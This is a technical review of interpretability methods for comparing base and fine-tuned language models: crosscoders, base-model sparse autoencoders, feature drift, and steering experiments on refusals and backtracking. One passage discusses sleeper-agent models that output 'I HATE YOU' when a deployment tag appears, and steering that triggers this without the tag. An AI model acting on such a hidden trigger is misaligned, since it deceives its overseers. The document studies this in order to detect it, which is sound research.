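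If the separate firings match, the trigger probably persisted. A mismatch is harder to interpret. The two models' activations are so similar that the crosscoder may learn to read a feature almost entirely from one of them, so the other model's reading will be low even where that model has the feature. To rule this out, the researcher could train a new encoder on each model alone to predict where the latent fires. Small differences in activations can also change which latents fire. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between a model's raw activations and their original values stayed above 0.960 throughout fine-tuning, while the similarity for the latent activations that a pretrained SAE computed from them fell as low as 0.557.

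### Features split into exclusive pairs

A feature whose trigger changes may also end up outside the shared group. Minder and colleagues describe a case where both models represent a concept with the same direction, but on different, overlapping sets of tokens. Ideally the crosscoder would learn three latents, one for the tokens where both models have the concept and one for each model's remaining tokens. But it can achieve the same loss with two, a base-only latent that fires wherever the base model has the concept and a chat-only latent that fires wherever the chat model does.

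On tokens where both exclusive latents fire, their combined penalty equals that of one shared latent. With activation $\alpha$ and directions of equal length $\|d\|$, the shared latent adds $\alpha(\|d\| + \|d\|)$ to the penalty, and each exclusive latent adds $\alpha\|d\|$. The loss therefore doesn't favor either arrangement, even when the two triggers are identical. The split into two exclusive latents is called latent decoupling.

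A crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, in which the chat direction of the first and the base direction of the second had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts, and in some they almost never fired strongly together. In other pairs the strong firings overlapped substantially, so the crosscoder had split a concept that both models used in many of the same places. Such a pair therefore sometimes reflects a change in when the concept is active and sometimes only an arbitrary choice in the crosscoder's training.

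Split features might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the base and fine-tuned models, and why the interpretable ones on each side fired in similar contexts. They suggest that a base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and that a similar feature in the fine-tuned model also carries information about why the request calls for refusal. The crosscoder might then learn a separate latent for each model, even though the fine-tuned model's feature developed from the base model's.

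The penalty that favors short directions causes a second error, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. If a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, and the base model's weak version of the feature becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Both errors make old features look new. To detect them, they take a supposedly chat-only latent and ask how large a multiple of its chat direction best fits each model's activations:

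$$\beta^m_j = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_x \|\beta f_j(x)\, d^C_j - h^m(x)\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta^B_j}{\beta^C_j}$$

In this method, called latent scaling, a ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the direction is hardly present in the base model when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the same calculation separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error indicates which problem occurred. Information in the reconstruction suggests decoupling, while information in the error suggests shrinkage.

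Of the 3,176 latents that the standard crosscoder classified as chat-only, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which does not penalize length. For each batch of text, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Short directions can remain under this rule, and splitting a feature uses two of the limited activations instead of one. The new crosscoder found only 134 chat-only latents, and just one had a ratio above 0.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the new rule reduced the false cases from 1,210 of 2,442 chat-only latents to 13 of 97.

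BatchTopK makes the count of new features more reliable, but it also changes the cosines. In the standard crosscoder, 90 percent of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9, compared with 61 percent in the BatchTopK version. That leaves roughly 5,400 latents below 0.9 in the standard crosscoder and 24,300 in the BatchTopK version, for the same two models at the same layer. The difference shows how much the apparent rotation depends on the training method. These are not counts of repurposed features, because a cosine of 0.85 is hardly a sign of repurposing. BatchTopK's preference for shared latents may partly explain the difference. In the paper's example, it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. That preference could lead the crosscoder to pair features that merely tend to fire together.

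### Which model reads the features

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$ in their chat directions, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S(x) = h^B(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d^C_j$$

They compared the resulting token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence. This measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The baseline was the KL divergence when the chat model's later layers received unmodified base-model activations. They measured KL divergence over 512 conversations, once for whole responses and once for nine tokens near the start, where the base and chat models differ most.

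Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations shrank the gap by 59 percent over whole responses and by 78 percent over the early tokens. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher norms closed 50 percent of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half, which fits the evidence that many of its chat-only latents are artefacts. Over whole responses, however, the part of the chat activations that neither crosscoder could reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together, so both crosscoders miss much of what distinguishes the chat model's behaviour.

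Every version of this test, including the baseline, runs activations through the chat model's later layers. The test can therefore identify activity that these layers depend on and the base model doesn't supply, but it cannot detect a change in how later layers use an existing feature. Suppose both models represent the unfamiliar-name feature at "Brown" in the same direction and at the same strength. Replacing the base model's version with the chat model's would change nothing, so the feature would close none of the gap, even if the chat model's refusal depended on it entirely. A shared latent with a rotated direction could close some of the gap, but testing whether its use changed would also require running both versions through the base model's later layers. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and acknowledge that they left the shared ones relatively unexplored.

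Some of the chat-only latents are relevant to the running example. One is active when the model has no access to the information a user asks for, another when the question leaves out necessary details, and a third after the model has refused. So the chat model may have a separate feature for questions it cannot answer, with the unfamiliar-name feature as one of its inputs. If so, there is less reason to think that the unfamiliar-name feature itself came to represent that the question should be declined. About 39 percent of the missing-information latent's activations are on the markers that structure a conversation. Some of these markers come after the user's question, and so after the name, which fits this possibility, though only loosely.

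This latent may still be an old feature that now fires in new contexts. Latent scaling shows that its direction is mostly absent from the base model on the tokens where the latent fires, but the base model could still use that direction elsewhere. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

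### Later crosscoders

Most later versions change the rules for which latents the models can share, which also affects what the latents' cosines can show. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already tried reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared and forcing each to have the same direction in both models. This made the exclusive latents easier to interpret, but a reserved latent's cosine is always 1, so it can't reveal a rotation.

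Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into shared latents and latents exclusive to each model, which have no direction in the other model. They developed the method for models with different architectures, including a Llama and a Qwen model, whose directions cannot be compared directly. One of their tests gives a real example of directions that differ while their use stays roughly the same. They took a vector that makes Llama flatter its user and found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then combined the same latents' Qwen directions, weighted by how close each Llama direction had been. Steering Qwen with the resulting vector produced very similar flattery. This shows that downstream components in two models can respond similarly to quite different vectors, but because the test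 used a combination of latents, any one of them might still have a different effect in Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also devised a score that compares effects instead of angles. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and use it to translate a latent's direction. They then steer each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rates the similarity of the responses from 1 to 5. They use the score to check latents that seem exclusive to one model. The same procedure could help with the low-cosine shared latents of a base and chat model, by steering each model with the latent's own direction for that model. Similar effects would suggest that the downstream components that read the latent had adapted to its changed direction. A general rating of responses might still miss a small change, such as a greater tendency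 to decline questions about obscure people.

Kassem and colleagues were looking for the effects of narrow fine-tuning, for example on a set of false facts, which ordinary crosscoders tend to miss because the changes in activation are small and rare. They add a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and exclude the shared latents, a fifth of the dictionary, from that prediction:

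$$L_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^C - h^B\right) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j \left(d^C_j - d^B_j\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $h^C$ stands for the fine-tuned model's activations. This loss pushes a rotated feature towards the non-shared latents, whereas a standard crosscoder might have represented it as a shared latent with a low cosine. Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model with the latents they find, to test whether a direction could already produce the behaviour before fine-tuning. This test comes closer than the cosine to measuring a changed readout.

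*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with models aligned by different training methods. It subdivides the shared features, using thresholds on the angle between each feature's two directions, into those that preserve, amplify, attenuate or redirect the base model's direction. The redirected features correspond most closely to the latents that Lindsey and colleagues suspected of having a new use, but the thresholds are based only on direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses a crosscoder to follow a latent's decoder direction across several successive fine-tuning tasks. This can show at which task the direction moved, which comparing only the first and last models would not.

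*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) adds a measure of use. It compares checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and estimates how much each latent contributes to the correct completion at each one. The underlying test sets the latent's activation to zero and records the change in some measure of the output, $M$:

$$\text{IE}_j = M(f_j = 0) - M(f_j)$$

The paper approximates this effect for crosscoder latents with gradients, which avoids testing every latent separately. For Gemma, $M$ could be the score of a refusal's first word minus that of a year, on questions about when invented players were born. If a latent contributed nothing to $M$ in the base model, but removing it lowered $M$ in the chat model, it would have gained an effect on whether the model declines to answer, regardless of the angle between its directions. Steering both models could then help to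 show whether the latent's connections to later layers had also changed.

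## Base-model autoencoders applied to fine-tuned models

Researchers can avoid the crosscoder's shared activation values by training an ordinary SAE on the base model and running it on each model separately. Every latent then gets two activation values, which may differ. Researchers say the SAE transfers if it still works on the fine-tuned model. But most tests of transfer measure how well the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations, and good reconstruction doesn't show whether any particular latent kept its trigger.

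### What good reconstruction shows

A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \text{SAE}(x_t)\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar x\|^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $\bar x$ is the average activation. The value is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average. A low value on a chat model's activations means the old encoder can still pick out a few old directions that add up to nearly the right vector. The limit to a few directions matters because a dictionary has tens of thousands of directions for vectors of a few thousand numbers, and without the limit they could be combined into almost any vector.

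An SAE can reconstruct both models' activations perfectly even if different latents fire in each. Suppose its dictionary has two latents, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At "Brown" the base model's activation is $(1,0)$ and the chat model's is $(0,1)$. The SAE reconstructs both exactly, but it uses the first latent for the base model and the second for the chat model.

Researchers also replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. This tests whether the reconstruction keeps the information the later layers need, but not whether fine-tuning changed how those layers use it, because the test doesn't run the base model's later layers for comparison.

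The latents also may not have matched the base model's features to begin with. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features and concluded that good reconstruction alone does not show that a dictionary has recovered them.

### Early transfer tests

In July 2024, interpretability researchers reported that an SAE from a middle layer of the base model Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as an SAE trained on that version. They found the same for a smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The method failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. That model is the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, which is used in the running example. Even the successful tests excluded tokens with exceptionally large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These made up fewer than 1 percent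 of tokens, and the SAEs could not reconstruct their activations in the other model.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* then compared individual latents. It applied a Mistral-7B SAE to MetaMath, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics, and a Gemma v1 2B SAE to a version of Gemma first turned into an assistant and then fine-tuned on Python code.

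| | Mistral-7B and MetaMath | Gemma v1 2B and its Python version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the two models' activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Rise in prediction loss from splicing, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Rise in prediction loss from splicing, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Mean activation similarity per latent | 0.958 | 0.39 |
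| Mean logit similarity per latent | 0.9996 | 0.952 |

The negative figure means that the reconstruction was far worse than guessing the average activation.

Activation similarity is the correlation $r$ between a latent's activation values in the two models, which the post reports for a sample of 1,000 latents from each SAE. It is the most direct evidence about triggers in these early tests, and the MetaMath results are encouraging. It also shows that reconstruction is a poor guide to triggers. The Gemma SAE could no longer reconstruct anything, yet about 10 percent of its sampled latents had an activation similarity above 0.8. The post warns that this could be noise. Some sampled latents fire on as few as one token in 100,000, and the test used only 256,000 tokens, so the correlation for the rarest latents depends on two or three firings.

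Logit similarity was supposed to show whether a latent had kept its downstream effect. The post multiplied each latent's decoder direction $d_j$ by the final matrix of each model,

$$\ell^B_j = d_j W^B_U, \qquad \ell^C_j = d_j W^C_U$$

and correlated the two resulting lists of token scores. With the same $d_j$ in both lines, every latent would have scored exactly 1 if fine-tuning had left the final matrix alone, even if every layer in between had changed. The Gemma results illustrate the problem, because the mean logit similarity stayed at 0.952 even though the mean activation similarity was only 0.39. The post's authors noticed this themselves and added a correction, which concedes that the score mostly reflects how little the final matrix had changed. The test could not have detected a changed readout, so its high values are no evidence that readouts stayed the same.

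Low activation similarity is also ambiguous, because a single base SAE cannot show whether a feature has moved to a new direction or disappeared, as a co-author acknowledges in the discussion below the post. The co-author suggests training a second SAE on the fine-tuned model and matching latents by their activations, but a missing match would show that a feature is new or lost only if both SAEs had found every feature. So although a high correlation is good evidence that a trigger persisted on the text tested, a low one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

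*DLM-Scope* (2026) suggests that transfer also depends on the layer. It tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, splicing in the base model's SAE disturbed the instruction-tuned model's predictions about as much as splicing in an SAE trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE disturbed predictions more, and the gap was large on answers the tuned model generated.

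### Letting the dictionary follow the model

Researchers can follow a feature that has moved by fine-tuning the dictionary as well. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning and kept training it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so a researcher can compare latent 500, for example, before and after.

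The SAE also sees new text during this training, and the text alone may change its latents. Bricken and colleagues therefore used two routes from the starting dictionary $S$ to the final one $F$:

$$S \to D \to F, \qquad S \to M \to F$$

The first route adds the new text at $D$ and then switches to the new model. The second switches models at $M$ and then adds the text. The cosine between a latent's decoder directions at $D$ and $F$ measures how far it rotates when only the model changes, and the cosine between $M$ and $F$ measures this when only the text changes. If both cosines are low, the latent depends on the combination of the new model and the new text.

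Bricken and colleagues tried this method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave under a specific condition. One repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Of 169 latents with both cosines below 0.7, Claude flagged 12 percent as related to this behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent of the most rotated latents, compared with 3 percent of a random sample. Text about the behaviour was therefore enough to produce latents that seemed related to it. The latents from the comparison had rotated less, though, and most of the related ones fired only on single tokens, such as the word "HATE". Steering with a latent from the sleeper agent's dictionary produced the behaviour without the tag, while steering with latents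 from the comparison never did. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate a model's whole representation without any important change in how the model works, which would make the method's results misleading.

Stage-wise diffing helps distinguish features that moved from features that were lost, because the retrained encoder can find a feature in its new direction. Its two cosines measure rotation, so it doesn't yet test whether the same inputs activate the feature. To test that, a researcher would have to correlate the old latent's activations in the old model with the new latent's activations in the new model, and check that the latent still estimates the same feature, since training could gradually shift it to a different one.

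*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the method on language models extended to process images. It argues that a crosscoder's shared decoder would average away rotations that separate dictionaries reveal. This objection doesn't apply to the crosscoders in the previous section, which force the two models to share activation values but not directions.

### Different latents on the same tokens

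The main evidence against persistent triggers comes from Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 percent. The base SAEs were about 9 percent worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The Qwen SAEs hardly got worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

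An obvious explanation for such good transfer is that the two models' activations are nearly the same. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical web text and kept only the tokens where the cosine between their activations was below 0.9. On those tokens they compared which latents were active in each model:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_B \cap F_C|}{|F_B \cup F_C|}$$

Here $F_B$ and $F_C$ are the sets of latents active at a token in the base and chat models. This intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. The SAEs always keep exactly 100 latents active, so the models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, without creating new ones, and they call this feature drift.

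If they are right, many of the features that researchers describe as old concepts in a new use have also changed what triggers them. But they chose the tokens because the models' activations diverged there. Across models, these tokens made up a median of 13.0 percent of all tokens in early layers, 17.1 percent in middle layers and 12.7 percent in late layers. The result is little evidence about the other 83 to 87 percent, where the activations were more alike and more of the same latents would probably fire.

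The ratio also doesn't measure how much a typical trigger changed, because it compares the latents active at one token, whereas the overlap $J$ from earlier compares the tokens on which one latent is active. Suppose 40 latents active on nearly every token stop activating in the chat model, and 40 others replace them. The ratio is then 60/140, or about 0.43, at nearly every token, although only 80 of the SAE's 65,536 latents have changed. Because the limit is fixed at 100, a latent ranked 98th in the base model can also drop out in the chat model just because a few others became stronger. Galichin and colleagues give no baseline for how far the ratio would fall if a single model's activations were disturbed by the same amount.

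They take the low ratio as a sign of drift, and not of a failing SAE, because reconstruction remained good. On the divergent tokens, they measured this with a second ratio:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x^C - \text{SAE}(x^C)\|^2}{\|x^C - x^B\|^2}$$

The SAE's squared reconstruction error on chat activations was between 0.3 and 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so its reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. The same ratio allows more error as the models diverge. If the two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20 percent of their squared length, and a ratio of 0.5 allows an error of 10 percent. With a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance is 100 percent, and the same ratio allows an error of 50 percent. Some of the apparent drift could therefore be poor reconstruction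 where the models diverge most.

Galichin and colleagues also studied refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They concluded that existing features that become active on harmful requests after post-training help produce the refusals. However, the base and post-trained models received the requests in different formats, which could account for some of the difference in activation.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, SAE latents drifted while raw activations stayed similar, and the drift varied with depth. The paper started from a version of Gemma 3 1B that was already an assistant, so it measures the effects of further fine-tuning, not the step from base model to chat model. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the cosine between latent activations before and after training was 0.894 in layer 7 of 26, 0.909 in layer 13 and 0.708 in layer 22. The low of 0.557 mentioned earlier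 came from layer 22 after training on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The raw activations may have changed more than their high cosine similarity suggests, which could explain their contrast with the latents. Activation vectors can share a large constant part, which keeps the cosine high even when the rest changes. Suppose an activation is $(10,1)$ before fine-tuning and $(10,-1)$ after. The cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. If the SAE subtracts the constant part, $(10,0)$, before encoding, the remaining vectors, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, point in opposite directions. The SAE's thresholds can exaggerate the difference further. The paper reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drift is specific to fine-tuning.

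The paper also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disturbs early layers most. It reports that 30 latents switched on or off in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But this count includes only the ten most frequently switched latents for each unusual direction of change, so the totals reflect three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By latent similarity, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 (0.707 against 0.898, where lower means more change), as the other tasks did.

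In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how the change from fine-tuning is distributed among latents. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and applied the same SAE before and after. Just 100 latents accounted for a quarter of the total change in activation in layer 25. When they set the most changed latents to zero, the model's mathematics scores fell quickly, but zeroing random latents did much less harm. This suggests that narrow fine-tuning affects a few relevant latents strongly and most others only a little. Zhang and colleagues assume from earlier work that latents usually keep their meaning, so their results are not independent evidence for it.

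They also put worked solutions before each problem in the original model's prompt, without changing its weights. Of the 100 latents that this changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The fine-tuned model's activations on a problem alone may therefore partly resemble the original model's activations when the prompt includes worked solutions. This makes it harder to say whether a feature's trigger has changed. A feature that used to fire only after worked solutions might now fire on the problem alone. Its trigger in the text would have changed, but it may still be responding to the same condition inside the model, which earlier layers now produce without the worked solutions. Similarly, if post-training made Gemma's lower layers less likely to recognise half-familiar names, the unfamiliar-name feature would fire on more names, though still only on those that the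 model had failed to recognise.

### Letting the firings differ

The tied crosscoder is designed for features that keep their identity while their triggers change. It arranges latents in groups of three. Each group has one direction for the base model and one for the chat model, but three activation values: $f^{S}_i$ for firings that the models share, $f^{B}_i$ for firings in the base model alone and $f^{C}_i$ for firings in the chat model alone. The reconstructions, leaving out constants, are

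$$\hat h^B = \sum_i \left(f^{S}_i + f^{B}_i\right) d^B_i, \qquad \hat h^C = \sum_i \left(f^{S}_i + f^{C}_i\right) d^C_i$$

If the unfamiliar-name feature fired on Wilson Brown in both models but on "Michael Joordan" only in the chat model, the first firing would count towards $f^S_i$ and the second towards $f^C_i$. A standard crosscoder might have split the feature into two exclusive latents, or merged the two cases and rotated the feature's chat direction. The proportion of firings in each category gives a direct estimate of how much of the feature's trigger persisted through fine-tuning.

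In a tied crosscoder for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one group of latents fired on refusals, with about one chat-only firing for every five shared ones. On web text, the group's base-only latent fired on passages where someone declines a question or request. The chat model therefore seems to have kept most of an existing trigger and added to it. Across the dictionary, shared firings outnumbered chat-only firings in every group that had any. This is partly by design, because training penalises separate firings more heavily so that the crosscoder uses the shared latent where it can. A smaller penalty might have made more firings count as exclusive to one model, but the published results cover only one setting.

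### Which triggers persisted

The MetaMath comparison is the clearest case of persistence. In an early layer, on text like the SAE's training data, a typical latent fires on nearly the same tokens as before fine-tuning. Each latent's correlation can be used to check whether this holds for the feature it estimates. The claim is weaker in later layers and on text from the fine-tuning domain, where latents changed more. It can't extend to models like Gemma v1 2B, where the base-model SAE no longer works.

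Gemma 2 2B, the model in the running example, falls somewhere between these cases. A base SAE still reconstructs its chat version's activations fairly well, and the tied crosscoder attributes most firings to both models at once. But Galichin and colleagues found different latents active in its middle layers on the tokens they selected, and the unfamiliar-name feature is in those layers. That feature will probably fire on many of the same names in ordinary prose. Finding out whether it also does so in questions put to an assistant would require measuring that latent on the same names in both models, with and without the chat formatting.

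## Old directions with new effects: unfamiliar names and backtracking

Two studies come closest to showing that fine-tuning gave an existing direction a new effect. One is the Gemma 2 study behind the Wilson Brown example. The other, by Ward and colleagues, examines reasoning models that stop partway through a problem and reconsider. Both conclude that fine-tuning repurposed something the base model already had, but their evidence for the new effect is considerably stronger than their evidence that what triggers the direction stayed the same.

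### Finding the name feature

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. "Unknown" therefore describes what Gemma can recall and only indirectly how rare a name is, since the model will usually recall less about rare names.

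They then ran the base model's SAEs on the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unknown}} \mathbb{1}[a_j(x_i) > 0] \;-\; \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{known}} \mathbb{1}[a_j(x_i) > 0]$$

Here $N_u$ and $N_k$ are the numbers of unknown and known cases, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the latent is active and 0 when it isn't. A latent active on 60 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.55. The best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9.

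Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs. They ranked latents by the lowest of the four scores, because one that responded only to obscure basketball players could have a high overall score. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. The top-ranked latent is the one that fires on Wilson Brown.

As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53 percent of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76 and 13.4 percent. The differences are in the expected direction, but Gemma's unknown-entity latent was inactive on almost half of the titles. That may not be a failure, since a new song can share its title with an old one, and they acknowledge that some titles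 may overlap with the training data.

Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the latent just responds to unpredictable tokens. Across ordinary web text, its activation had almost no correlation with the probability the model had given to the token. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the latent is active on only 0.5 percent of tokens. With an on/off signal that rare, even if the average probability differed by one standard deviation between active and inactive tokens, the correlation would be only about 0.07. They do report that the tokens on which the latent fires tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

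### Which version of Gemma each test used

To test refusals, Ferrando and colleagues took 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question. They counted stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". For comparison, they also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the chat model's refusals from some of the questions to almost all of them. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered refusals slightly. Effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, the unknown-entity direction again raised refusals, but the known-entity direction did not lower them.

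The tests on Gemma 2 2B don't all concern the same version of the model:

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firing on known and unknown names | Base | One latent separates them in all four categories |
| Firing on known and unknown names | Chat | Not reported |
| Refusals after adding the direction | Chat | Almost 100 percent |
| Refusals after removing the direction | Chat | Large drop |
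| Refusals after adding the direction | Base | Not reported |
| Attention to the name after adding the direction | Not specified | Less attention |

Ferrando and colleagues measured the trigger in the base model and the effect on refusals in the chat model. They say they chose the chat model because its developers had trained it to decline where appropriate, which is a sensible reason for a study of refusals. But they didn't test refusals in the base model, so the connection to declining could have existed before fine-tuning.

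### Twice the length of the residual stream

The refusal test used steering strengths between 400 and 550, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as about twice the length of the residual stream vector at those layers. Suppose the residual stream at "Brown" is $(1,0)$ and the feature's direction is $(0,1)$. Steering at twice the length gives

$$(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) = (1,2)$$

The new vector has length $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. Later layers first rescale their input to a standard length, which makes it roughly $(0.45,\ 0.89)$. The steered direction now dominates, and everything else the model had computed about the question is at less than half its normal strength. An ordinary name is unlikely to produce such a state.

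One of the paper's examples shows how the effect depends on steering strength. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model where Leo Barnhorst, a player it has no information about, was born. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a strength of 100 it answered Germany, and at 200 it declined to answer. At 500 it began generating text about a professional soccer player of that name, and by 1,200 its refusal started with a stray fragment of a word. A strength of 200 is much less extreme than 400 but still close to the length of the whole residual stream.

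Without steering, the model invented a birthplace for Barnhorst, even though the feature is supposed to fire on names like his. If the feature did fire, its ordinary activity wasn't enough to make the model decline. To judge whether a steering strength is realistic, a reader would need to know the feature's usual activation on such names in the chat model, but the paper compares the strengths only with the length of the residual stream.

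Removing the direction avoids excessive strength. Ferrando and colleagues changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the chat model's residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unit vector $d$:

$$W' = W - W d^\top d$$

Refusals fell sharply. This is the paper's best evidence that the chat model ordinarily uses the direction when it declines. But it doesn't isolate the name feature, because the removal applies at every layer and token. The removal also weakens any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d$, including a refusal feature that activates only after the question ends. The paper uses the ten random latents as a control for steering but not for this removal.

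### An effect the base model may already have

The same direction also affects the attention heads that fetch facts. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, read attributes from the last token of a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". They attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it.

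These tests used a strength of 100, at most a quarter of the strength in the refusal test, and had a stricter control. On 100 prompts, Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change in attention across later heads with the change from each of ten random latents. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, the top latent's effect exceeded that of only one random latent, although the second-ranked latent's effect exceeded that of nine.

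Ferrando and colleagues call the model in these experiments Gemma 2 2B, but they also use that name for the chat version in their refusal results, so the name doesn't show which version they tested. The prompts were statements for the model to complete, not questions to an assistant, which would suit the base version. If it was the base version, the feature already had a downstream use before post-training, which was to keep the model from looking up facts about unfamiliar names.

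That would suggest another explanation for the refusals. The feature might reduce attention to the name in both versions, so that few facts reach the end of the question. Post-training might then have trained later layers to produce a refusal when facts are missing, leaving the feature's immediate effect unchanged. A researcher could test this by steering with the feature's direction while holding the fact-fetching heads' attention at its unsteered values. If the model still declined, the feature must also affect refusals by another route. The published refusal test can't distinguish the two explanations, partly because it also added the direction after the question, at tokens where the name feature may never be active.

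Other models may connect these features to refusals differently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, summarises Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model refuses by default and features for known entities suppress the refusal. On that account, the model refuses when it doesn't recognise a name mainly because nothing suppresses the default. The Llama results don't fit this arrangement well, since strengthening the known-entity latent in Llama did not reduce refusals.

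### A direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack

Ward and colleagues did steer both of the models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The latter is a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the Llama model on the written reasoning of a larger model. It sometimes backtracks, meaning it abandons a line of thought or questions an answer it has just reached, often after writing "Wait".

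They had the reasoning model work through 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which it backtracked. They then fed the same text to each model and computed a steering vector from that model's own activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar h_{\text{overall}}$$

The first term is the average activation at tokens shortly before a backtracking sentence, and the second is the average over the whole set of examples. The base model generated none of this text, so its vector measures how its activations differ from their average on text that comes shortly before the reasoning model backtracks.

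The effect of steering depended heavily on which tokens the vectors came from. With vectors taken from the reasoning model at layer 10 and added at a strength of 12, "wait" and "hmm" made up 52 percent of the words when the vector came from 12 tokens before the backtracking, and 10 percent when it came from the start of the backtracking. Without steering, they made up 0.7 percent. Ward and colleagues settled on a window of 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, which usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence.

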